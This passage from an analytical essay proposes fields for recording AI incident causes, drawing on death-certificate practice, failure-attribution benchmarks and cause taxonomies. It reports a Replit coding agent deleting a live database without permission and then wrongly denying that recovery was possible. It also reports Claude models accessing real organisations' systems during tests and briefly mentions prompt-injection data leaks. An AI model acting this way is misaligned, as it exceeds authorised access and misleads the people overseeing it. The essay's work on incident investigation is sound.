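Behind every software fault is a decision that someone could have made differently, whereas a certifier who traces a death to arteriosclerosis can reasonably stop there because nobody designed the human heart. The Therac-25 overdoses happened because parts of the program shared data unsafely, but also because its manufacturer, AECL, had decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections of earlier machines and had left software faults out of its 1983 safety analysis. Leveson and Turner consider the particular coding error less important than the unsafe design around it, and warn that naming a single cause for an accident is usually a serious mistake.

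The definition of a fault doesn't specify how far back to trace a failure's causes. In an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell admit that one can always ask why programmers make mistakes. "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion," they write, and the stopping point depends on who is asking. A repair shop might stop at a broken chip, while a physicist would want to know why it broke.

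An AI incident record therefore needs an explicit rule for where to stop tracing causes, which the death certificate gets from its form and the WHO coding rules. A workable rule is to stop at the last fault that the system's developer or deployer could have repaired, and to list the decisions behind it separately. Listing them separately also keeps blame out of the cause field. Avižienis and colleagues include incompetence among the origins of faults, but they think that where people have died or lost money, establishing incompetence probably takes a board of inquiry or a court. An editor working from news reports cannot establish it.

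Medicine also has the advantage of a standard list, the International Classification of Diseases, while AI has many competing lists of harms and causes. Paeth and colleagues mention a review of such lists that covered 172 papers and other resources. Until one list prevails, a record should keep the cause in plain words next to any category, as WHO recommends for death certificates, because an editor will need those words whenever the categories change. The record should also name the list each category came from.

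### When the party with the evidence may be liable

AECL was best placed to know about the Therac-25 accidents because it made the machine and received reports from several hospitals, but it also had the most to lose. The hospital in Tyler asked AECL whether there had been other overdoses. According to the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff said they knew of none. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since AECL must at least have known about the Hamilton accident. The law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA.

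When a patient dies after a surgical error, a medical examiner can perform an independent autopsy. An outsider investigating an AI failure has no equivalent physical evidence and relies mostly on logs, which companies usually write for debugging. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that such logs don't prove who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or whether any are missing. The parties can dispute all three when money is at stake.

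Audita is a system for groups of AI agents and robots that send each other commands. Agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task in steps. Each agent signs every message it sends and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. After an accident, it discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and tests the rest by replay.

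Audita also handles a case that the but-for test gets wrong. Suppose two agents each send a robot a command, and either command alone would have caused the injury. If either command were removed, the other would still cause the injury, so the test counts neither as a cause. Audita instead gives each command a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other things that would have to change before this command alone decided the outcome. A command that already decided the outcome alone scores 1, and each of the two redundant commands scores ½.

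If someone deletes messages, Audita reports a wider range of possible responsibility, and the deletion never clears anyone outright. This is a sensible rule for any incident record. If a company can't produce its logs, the entry should be marked uncertain rather than clear the company's system.

Audita's guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that nobody steals a signing key and that agents influence each other only through the recorded messages. Du and Chen tested it on agents solving maths problems and on incidents modelled on public reports of robot accidents. It identified responsibility correctly in the modelled incidents, but Du and Chen had planted the causes themselves, so it is unclear how well Audita would work in a real dispute. It also can't help with an accident that happened before anyone installed it.

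### Why AI failures are harder to replay

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If a system fails on average once in 20 runs, the chance that 20 reruns will all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 reruns. A day of testing like AECL's would prove even less about such a system.

Randomness also makes delta debugging less reliable. If a test in Zeller's example had passed by luck, the search would have continued among the wrong changes or ended with a combination of changes that had nothing to do with the failure. The remedy is to repeat each test and compare failure rates, which takes more computation and gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

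Fixing the random choices in advance isn't always enough to reproduce a model's output. Du and Chen found that a server handling several requests at once may do its arithmetic in a slightly different order, and the rounding differences can change the output. They could guarantee exact replay only with a fixed copy of the model, fixed random choices and one run at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models that a company hosts and outsiders use over the internet, Audita can provide only statistical evidence from repeated runs. If the company has since changed or retired the model, an outsider may have nothing to rerun. A record should therefore include the exact model version and settings, and whether anyone has kept a working copy.

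Logs also lack much of what an investigator needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, along with everything each agent had received and produced. Their automated investigator found the step where the run went wrong in 30% of cases. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figure fell to 17%. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step raised the figure only from 30.3% to 33.3%. In this test, complete logs helped more than reruns, so a company with limited resources should save the inputs first.

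Some faults have no location in the code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and a harmful habit may come from many training examples or from several changes that are harmless separately. OpenAI suspected such a combination of changes when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering in 2025. Delta debugging would require retraining the model for every test. Other methods need less computation and estimate how much each training example influenced a model, but the language model experiments in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) only go up to about one billion parameters, far below the size of leading models. For most failures of this kind, the evidence supports no cause more specific than "training", and the record should not name a particular dataset without a test.

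Many models produce pages of written reasoning before they act. This reasoning can suggest a cause to test, but it isn't enough to establish one, because Google reported in October 2026 that it can leave out shortcuts that the model took.

### Automated attribution in agent logs

When a team of AI agents fails, its log may contain hundreds of messages, and researchers have tried to get software to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first standard test, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs. For each run, the software must name the responsible agent and the step with the "decisive error". An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the run continued correctly from there. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

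Three experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours labeling the failures. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before they discussed them. In 2025, the best automated accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Results have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly chose step 16. Over all 184 runs, it identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases and the faulty step in 52.7%.

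The highest scores come from failures that researchers created on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger test, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known by experiment. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and word fragments in them. It found the right step in 90.86% of the text-based runs but did far worse on failures that arose naturally.

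| Test | Origin of the failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Chen and colleagues, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | Not reported | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs | Inserted | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
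| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Inserted | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 90.9% |

Chen and colleagues made the TraceElephant collection. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the methods used different models and amounts of information, and none used the strongest models of late 2026, but the gap between natural and inserted failures is still too large to ignore. Duan and colleagues' program had thousands of labelled examples to learn from in Who&When Pro and only about 200 in TraceElephant, which could explain part of the gap. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognize. On agent systems that it had not seen in training, the program found the right step in 49.0% of runs, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

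For an incident record, the type of error matters as much as the step where it occurred. Deng and colleagues' method found the step in 80.3% of the inserted failures but identified the type in only 41.0%. Duan and colleagues' program reached 78.9%, but it was trained on labelled examples from the same test, which a company investigating a new kind of failure wouldn't have.

Finding the fault is difficult partly because there isn't always one right answer. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the check failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a test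 of 289 runs that experts labelled from more than one perspective. A record that names a responsible step should therefore state the rule used to select it, because two companies using different rules will count the same failure differently.

On natural failures, even the best of these methods misses the exact step almost half the time, so its answer shouldn't be recorded as an established cause. These methods can still save an investigator work by suggesting which steps to replay first. On 126 of the natural failures in Who&When, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the right step first only 37.5% of the time, but ranked it in the top three 77.8% of the time.

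### What still carries over from medicine

"The model hallucinated" only restates that the output was false, just as "cardiac arrest" on a death certificate only restates that the person died. A better entry would give what led to the false output, for example that a search tool returned an empty page and the system had no instruction to stop.

The column for time from onset to death is also worth copying. If a company blames an update it released on Tuesday for a failure that users had already reported on Monday, the update did not start the chain of events. An editor can check this from public reports, without access to the system.

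Default diagnoses are as much of a risk in software as in hospitals. Du and Chen included true accidents in their tests, where no agent was to blame, and found that language models acting as judges always blamed one anyway. When AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce a failure, they also chose a familiar kind of cause, first a switch and then an electrical problem. If a form requires a cause, investigators will name one even when they don't know it, so the option to enter "undetermined" matters for automated investigators as well as for people.

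Evidence also has to reach the person who keeps the record. The Yakima hospital had "cause unknown" on file when Hager reproduced the fault in April 1986. Its staff did not re-examine the patient until February 1987, after the machine had overdosed someone else there. They found a chronic skin ulcer and dead tissue under the skin, and concluded that she had received an overdose.

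## Choosing the cause categories

An investigator can explain one AI failure in ordinary sentences, but counting how many failures had the same cause requires categories. Researchers, companies and international bodies have drawn up many sets of categories. Most of these sets classify different things, so one incident can have a correct place in several.

### One incident under six schemes

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live company database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that a code freeze was in force, so nobody should have changed the live system. The agent ran commands without permission and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not restore the data, but he recovered the data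 anyway.

The AI Incident Database classifies the Replit incident with a causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which has three fields. "Entity" records the main cause, such as a person or an AI system. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and "timing" records the stage in the system's life when the failure occurred. The database labels this incident "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". These labels are reasonable, but they would also fit a case where a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug.

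The taxonomy was designed for risks, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, and others later applied it to incidents. Its definition of "entity" still refers to whatever a text *presents* as the main cause, which may differ from what an investigation would find. The AI Incident Database notes that software assigned the labels in the Replit case.

Engineers usually want to know which technical weakness was involved. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) has three linked lists for this purpose. Pittaras and McGregor apply them to a translation error in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Facebook's software had translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator took the system's goal, translation, from the news reports and looked up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator then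 used those incidents and experts' knowledge of translation software to infer two likely causes, "limited training data" and "distributional bias" (skewed patterns in the data).

Because outsiders rarely know the cause for certain, annotators mark each GMF label "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means the failure almost certainly contributed to the incident, and "potential" means it probably did. Annotators also attach the passages that support each label and can explain their reasoning in a comment. In the first 41 incidents, they marked 48.68% of labels "known" and the rest "potential".

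Looking up similar incidents helps when a news story has few technical details, but it can also spread a guess. If early annotators choose "distributional bias" for translation errors, later ones will see that label and may repeat it, much as physicians choose heart disease because it is common in the statistics. Readers can catch some unsupported guesses by checking whether the supporting passages justify the label.

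GMF labels don't show how the causes are connected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from accident investigation that treats causes as a chain. System factors include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Either can lead to a cognitive error, which is the last link before the incident.

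A cognitive error can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, which is an error of observation. Building its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one was available would be an error of decision-making. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people.

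In the Replit case, an investigator could record the agent's access to the live database as a contextual factor and its unauthorised commands as a cognitive error. Choosing among the four types of cognitive error would be harder without logs, because the agent might have overlooked, misunderstood or disregarded the freeze. Ezell and colleagues have the same difficulty with their own example, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that exposed confidential data. Public information does not show whether Copilot failed to recognise a malicious instruction or recognised it and complied.

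Companies that run AI services often want to know which part broke. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorts 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers into four categories: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model), and operations. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers products that combine several AI components. It derives 23 failure modes from 150 incidents and groups them by where the failure began: retrieval of documents, generation of text, tools, orchestration (coordinating the steps), or integration (passing data between components).

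The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a framework mainly for describing incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 criteria from four existing sources to 29, seven of them mandatory. The criteria cover subjects such as the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the system's task. The paper suggests that policymakers may need additional guidelines to collect information about causes from people with privileged access. A regulator that adopts the framework will therefore probably want a separate section for causes.

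The table shows how an editor might classify the Replit deletion under each scheme. Only the MIT entry comes from a published record.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Sample categories | Possible entry for Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the event, whether it was intended, and when | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and its technical weaknesses | Generalization failure, limited dataset, unsafe exposure or access | Unsafe exposure or access |
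| Ezell and colleagues | Links in a chain leading to an agent's error | System prompt, excessive tool access, error of understanding | Excessive tool access, then an error of a type not yet known |
| Paul and Nandy | The component boundary where the failure began | Stale document index, tool timeout, endless retries | Tool failure |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | The part of a model-hosting service that failed | Faulty machine, invalid model settings, timeout | Outside the scheme's scope |
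| OECD framework | The event, its setting and its harm | Harm details, economic context, task and output | Loss of business data |

A database can use several of these schemes at once, as Sidhu and colleagues argue, because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database hosts several, though its editors have not applied any of them to every incident. Readers can be misled if they take a label from one kind of scheme as an answer to another kind of question. For example, the Replit record also carries the label "lack of capability or robustness", from MIT's list of risk areas, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about why the agent ignored the freeze.

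### What agreement between labellers shows

Categories are of little use for counting if two people put the same incident in different ones. Researchers often test this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two sets of labels match with how often they would match by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

*A* is the share of incidents on which the labels match, and *C* is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

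The correction for chance matters when one category is very common. Ranganathan and colleagues placed about 60% of their incidents under the inference engine, 20% under infrastructure, 16% under model configuration and 4% under operations. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 43% of the time.

To test their scheme, the researchers took 31 incidents that five engineers had already labelled and had them independently labelled again. They report about 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.89. If the sample had the same mix of categories as the full set, 29 matches out of 31 would give a kappa of 0.89 and 28 would give 0.83, so a single incident noticeably changes the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

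Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84, but they measured it "after two reconciliation rounds". In reconciliation, labellers discuss where their answers differ and usually change some labels or definitions, so the later score partly measures how well the discussion worked. It shows that two researchers who built the list together could come to read it in the same way, but not that an editor elsewhere would choose the same labels from the written definitions alone.

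Ranganathan and colleagues' test was closer to that situation. They settled their disagreements on a pilot set, revised the rulebook and then measured agreement on labels that nobody had yet reconciled, but the labellers were still insiders. A regulator considering a scheme for many companies should ask for an agreement score from people who did not help write the scheme, on incidents they had not discussed.

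Paul and Nandy's labellers also had an easier task than most record keepers. The study included only incidents with a documented root-cause analysis, so the labellers had to classify a cause that somebody else had found. An editor working from three news stories has to infer the cause before classifying it, and two editors may infer different causes. Pittaras and McGregor plan to treat such disagreement as useful information, since it often means that a failure is hard to diagnose from outside.

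A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two physicians who both write "heart disease" whenever they are unsure will often agree on the wrong cause.

### Two rules for picking one cause

Annotators in the GMF pilot gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes. Anyone making a table that counts each incident only once has to choose which of its causes to count.

Ranganathan and colleagues choose the factor that appears first in the incident summary. The rule is quick to apply, and two people reading the same summary will usually pick the same factor, which probably raised the study's kappa. But the result depends on which factor the engineer who wrote the summary happened to mention first. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers describe the rule as giving priority to the "earliest/specific root cause", which could be a different factor.

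Coders of death certificates look for the start of the causal chain. Word order can still affect their choice, as in WHO's example of the carpet and the weak heart, but they use it only after checking which sequences make medical sense.

One of Paul and Nandy's incidents shows the difference between the two rules. A company's AI system answered questions from a collection of documents. It used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to find the documents closest in meaning to each question. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but the system still used the old one for questions. The two sets of numbers were no longer comparable, so the system retrieved irrelevant documents and the language model wrote fluent, wrong answers from them. This went on for nine days before a user's complaint led to an investigation.

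The chain starts with the index, so the start-of-chain rule classifies the incident as a retrieval failure. The first-mention rule would classify it as a generation failure if an engineer's summary began, "The assistant gave false answers because it received irrelevant documents," but as a retrieval failure if the summary began with the scheduled job.

Across many incidents, this can change which problem looks most common. Paul and Nandy attribute 16 of their 150 incidents to outdated or mismatched indexes and count them under retrieval. If all 16 summaries had opened with the false answers, the first-mention rule would have moved them to generation:

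| Category | Counted by where the failure began | If the 16 summaries opened with the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 (25%) | 22 (15%) |
| Generation | 31 (21%) | 47 (31%) |
| Tools, orchestration and integration | 81 (54%) | 81 (54%) |

A manager who saw the first set of figures would spend money on checking indexes, while one who saw the second might replace the language model, even though it had worked as designed.

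The start-of-chain rule also has a weakness, in that the available categories limit how far back the chain can go. Someone scheduled the job that changed the embedding model, and apparently no test caught the mismatch. Paul and Nandy leave organisational failures out of their list, so their chain starts at the index. The same incident could fall under poor control of changes if the list included that category.

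Overlapping categories cause trouble under either rule. In one of Ranganathan and colleagues' case studies, bursts of requests overloaded image and reasoning models, and users received errors and timeouts. The researchers link the pattern both to badly balanced traffic, which they class as an operational failure, and to timeouts, which they class as an inference engine failure. Only six of their 156 incidents count as operational, so reclassifying six more as operational would double that category.

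### Whether one cause is enough

Many safety researchers would object to choosing only one cause. Leveson and Turner raised this objection in the case of the Therac-25. AI failures, too, often involve more than one component. In 34% of the incidents Paul and Nandy studied, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others.

A single label can also hide a possible repair. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends private data to a stranger after reading a malicious web page. The developer could improve the filter on incoming text, and the deployer could block the site. If the record lists only the weak filter, the deployer may not realise that they have anything to fix.

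The case for recording one cause per incident is that the totals are easier to interpret. The 41 incidents in the GMF pilot average 3.78 causes each, which produces about 155 entries. If next year's annotators are more thorough and find five causes per incident, nearly every category will grow even if AI systems have become no less reliable. With one cause per incident, the totals add up to the number of incidents, and a stated rule for choosing the cause lets people compare one year or company with another.

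This is a good reason to use one cause in a summary table, but it doesn't justify deleting the others from the record. If the record keeps the whole chain, anyone who dislikes the rule can recount with a different one. The publisher can also add a second table showing how many records mention each cause anywhere. Its counts will add up to more than the number of incidents, but it will show causes that rarely start a chain and often make the outcome worse.

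### A usable set of fields

Most of what a record needs is already in the death certificate or one of the six schemes. A workable form would have these fields:

| Field | What the certifier enters |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | The immediate cause on line a, what led to it on line b, and so on, with the time when each began. Two causes share a line if the event needed both and neither led to the other |
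| Contributing factors | Anything that made the event more likely or worse but was not a link in the chain |
| Kind of event | Failure, misuse, attack or undetermined |
| Setting | Testing or deployment |
| Category codes | A code for each cause, with the name and version of the list |
| Free text | The certifier's own words beside every code |
| Cause not listed | A description of the cause and a suggested name for it |

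The kind of event corresponds to the manner of death. In a case of misuse, somebody uses a working system to do harm, as the fraudster with the cloned voice did. In an attack, somebody deliberately makes a system go wrong. In a failure, nobody intended the harm.

The kind of event needs its own field because the same fault can lead to more than one kind. For example, the chatbot's broken identity check can lead to an attack if an impostor exploits it, or to a failure if an honest customer mistypes a username and gets into a stranger's account. Both events should have the same cause code because the engineer has to repair the same check. If "attack" were a cause code, a certifier might choose it for the first event and never record the broken check.

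Editors will probably disagree about this field, as medical examiners do about the manner of death. Written definitions with borderline examples would prevent some of the disputes.

The option for unlisted causes is meant to prevent false entries like those of the New York physicians. GMF avoids a closed list by letting annotators create new labels, but this slows annotation. Pittaras and McGregor report that an annotator who also has to create labels needs 20 to 30 minutes per incident, compared with three to five minutes when suitable labels exist. Different annotators may also invent different names for the same cause, which would make the records less consistent.

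A fixed list goes out of date, however. Sidhu and colleagues note that with a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Constantly changing the list would solve that problem but make it hard to compare one year with the next.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the list fixed for a set period and require a description whenever a certifier chooses "not listed". Editors can review these descriptions, for example once a year, and add a category when several describe the same cause. They should publish the date of the change and use the descriptions to recode older records.

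### The Replit deletion in these fields

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had been working in development, the area for building and testing software, and had deleted data from production, the live system. For this to happen, the agent had to both run the commands and be able to reach live data. Neither condition led to the other, so both belong on line a.

The missing separation between development and production databases goes on line b, below the agent's access to live data. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said that Replit had begun to separate the two databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". This supports the entry because it suggests that separation alone would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent did.

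The agent's own conduct is harder to explain. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This explanation is a poor basis for an entry because the agent had also been wrong about whether he could recover the data, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what led to its actions. Until somebody examines the logs or replays the run, line b should list the reason for the commands as not established.

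The wrong answer about recovery should not appear in the chain, because the agent gave it after the deletion. It was a separate failure, and it could have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

The case also shows why the certifier's words and sources should stay beside the codes. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "permanent data loss" as a result. But in a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". A reader who saw only a code for permanent loss could not notice the mistake.

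### Anthropic's test incidents in these fields

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.

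Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models' conduct: reasoning biased towards continuing, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

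The evidence for the second kind of cause came partly from replay. In September, Anthropic published the results of running the models again from points within the original runs, with the evidence in front of them changed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which it had not yet studied in the same depth. The three main incidents turned out to have different causes on the models' side:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
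- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model first concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. In most reruns it continued, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

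One record for all three would lose these differences. Each incident should have its own, with a link to a shared entry for the open connection. The table sets the Mythos 5 incident beside the Replit deletion:

| Field | Replit | Anthropic, Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent deleted data from a live database | Model gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems |
| Line a | Agent ran commands without permission, and it could reach live data | Model continued despite strong evidence that the systems were real, and the test had an open internet connection |
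| Line b, behind the conduct | Not established | Not established |
| Line b, behind the access | No separation between development and live databases | Misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner |
| Contributing factors | The freeze did not block the agent's commands | Instructions wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on targets; no live monitoring stopped the run |
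| Kind of event | Failure | Failure |
| Setting | Deployment | Testing |

Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, so "not established" is the accurate entry even after a long investigation. The company was also investigating its own product, and it has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the incidents separately.

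The Anthropic incident was a failure, even though the model attacked a company, because the testers had set it a simulated exercise and nobody meant to harm a real organisation. The definitions work only if certifiers apply them to what people intended. The setting field also matters here, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anyone estimating how often those products cause harm would need to leave such incidents out.

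Choosing one cause for the statistics is difficult in both cases. The start-of-chain rule doesn't identify a single cause for the Anthropic incident, because two chains meet on line a. The connection was open before the run began, but the model's tendencies came from its training, which was earlier still. The form therefore needs a written tie-break rule. One option is to choose the fault whose repair would most certainly have prevented the event. Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet as planned would have prevented the incidents, so the cause under this rule would be the open connection. For Replit, it would be the missing separation between databases.

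Both incidents would then count as configuration problems, and the models' conduct would disappear from the main table. That would be misleading, as a further incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Because the connection was not accidental, the same tie-break would probably select the model's conduct as the cause. A table of single causes would then put the two Mythos 5 incidents in different categories, and only the second table, which counts every cause mentioned, would show that both involved reckless conduct.

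## Stating how certain the cause is

The Replit and Anthropic records both list the reason for the model's conduct as "not established". Anthropic had looked for the reason without finding it, but the Replit record doesn't show whether anyone had examined the logs. A certainty term, a word attached to a cause to show how well the evidence supports it, can distinguish such cases.

Death certificates already use terms for how certain a cause is. AI record keepers can borrow these terms but will need to define them, because US guidance leaves a lot to the physician's judgement and coders discard most of the terms before anyone compiles the statistics.

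### The terms on a death certificate

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lets people who certify deaths qualify the cause when they are unsure of it. How confident they can be depends on their training, the patient's history, the test results and any autopsy.

On a death certificate, "probable" before a diagnosis means the certifier thinks the diagnosis is the most likely cause but has not confirmed it. "Presumed" means much the same, and hospital coding rules in Canada and the UK list the two words together. "Undetermined" means the certifier cannot name a cause. "Pending" means the certifier still expects an answer, and on the US form it applies to the manner of death.

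Sources disagree about whether a physician may write "undetermined" as the cause of death. In 2005, Swain and colleagues told family doctors that they may record a "probable" diagnosis or a cancer that has spread from an unknown site. But they also wrote that the cause of death has no "uncertain" or "unknown" category, and that physicians should refer such cases to the medical examiner. According to *Natural causes*, the CDC instead recommends "undetermined natural causes" for such deaths, which coders file under R99, the code for ill-defined and unspecified causes. The New York survey also treated "undetermined" as a permitted answer, though only 20.8% of residents knew about the options.

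Taken literally, Swain and colleagues' statement doesn't fit current practice. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) coding manual, *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026*, lists 26 phrases, such as "cause unknown" and "etiology uncertain", that coders should expect to find on certificates. But their advice has a sound reason behind it, since an unexplained death may turn out to be a poisoning or an injury, which a treating physician usually can't certify. A certifier can't honestly write "undetermined *natural* causes" until someone has considered unnatural ones. The useful question for an AI record is therefore who may enter "undetermined", and after how much investigation.

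For injuries and poisonings, WHO's guide also puts "undetermined intent" and intent "not recorded or stated as unknown" under separate headings. If someone investigated a fall and couldn't tell whether the person had jumped, that is a finding, whereas a form with no entry for intent may mean that nobody investigated.

### How coders treat expressions of doubt

WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* tells coders to ignore words such as "apparently", "presumably", "probably" and "possibly", because an uncertain diagnosis is "of better use to mortality statistics than no diagnosis at all". NCHS has the same rule and also tells coders not to prefer conditions that the certifier stated without doubt. If a certificate gives "hemorrhage of stomach" on the top line and "probable ulcers of the stomach" below it, coders record the cause as a stomach ulcer with bleeding.

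A physician who names two candidates gets a very different result:

| The certifier writes | The coder records |
|---|---|
| Primary site unknown, possibly stomach | Stomach cancer |
| Stroke or heart attack | Unspecified disease of the circulatory system |
| Gallbladder colic or coronary thrombosis | Other general symptoms and signs |
| Coronary occlusion or war injuries | Ill-defined and unspecified causes |

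The first example comes from WHO and the other three from NCHS. Suppose a physician thinks a heart attack is slightly more likely than a stroke to have caused a death. If the physician writes "possible heart attack", the death is counted as a heart attack. Listing both possibilities would tell a reader more, but the death would then be counted only as an unspecified circulatory disease.

WHO's reason makes sense for a table that needs one cause per death. If coders dropped every doubtful diagnosis, diseases that are hard to confirm would almost disappear from the figures. But the statistics leave out the doubt the physician recorded on the certificate, so a person reading the national total for heart disease cannot tell how many of those deaths were only "probable", even if the office has followed WHO's advice and stored the certifier's exact words.

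Recording a cause as "undetermined" affects the coding. In one of NCHS's examples, the four lines on the death certificate read "cardiac arrest", "stroke", "cause unknown" and "diabetes". The coder stops at "cause unknown" and selects the stroke, rather than the diabetes, as the underlying cause.

If nobody replaces "pending investigation" as the manner of death, the death can also end up in the injury figures. A subdural haematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and the skull, can result from an injury or a disease. When a certificate lists one alongside a disease, NCHS tells coders to treat the bleed as an injury if the manner of death is "pending investigation" or "could not be determined", and as a disease if it is "natural".

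Hospitals also code uncertain diagnoses for living patients, and their rules offer some alternatives. Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Coding rules for uncertain and "ruled out" diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11*, compared the rules in several countries:

| Where | What coders do with "probable" and similar words |
|---|---|
| US, hospital inpatients | Code the diagnosis as if a doctor had established it |
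| US, outpatients | Code the symptoms instead |
| South Africa | Code the symptoms instead |
| UK | Code a "probable" heart attack as a heart attack, but "abdominal pain – likely appendicitis" as abdominal pain |
| Canada | Code the diagnosis and add the prefix "Q" to show that it is uncertain |

The US inpatient rule lets a hospital claim payment for treating a disease that it suspected but never confirmed, so US and South African hospital totals for a disease do not measure the same thing.

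Canada's rule is the best model for an incident database. One extra letter marks a case as doubtful, so the case stays in the total and anyone can produce a second total without the doubtful cases. ICD-11 has optional codes for "provisional" and "differential" diagnoses (a differential diagnosis is a list of candidates) that can serve a similar purpose, though Atolagbe and colleagues think both terms need clearer definitions.

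### A scale that ties each grade to evidence

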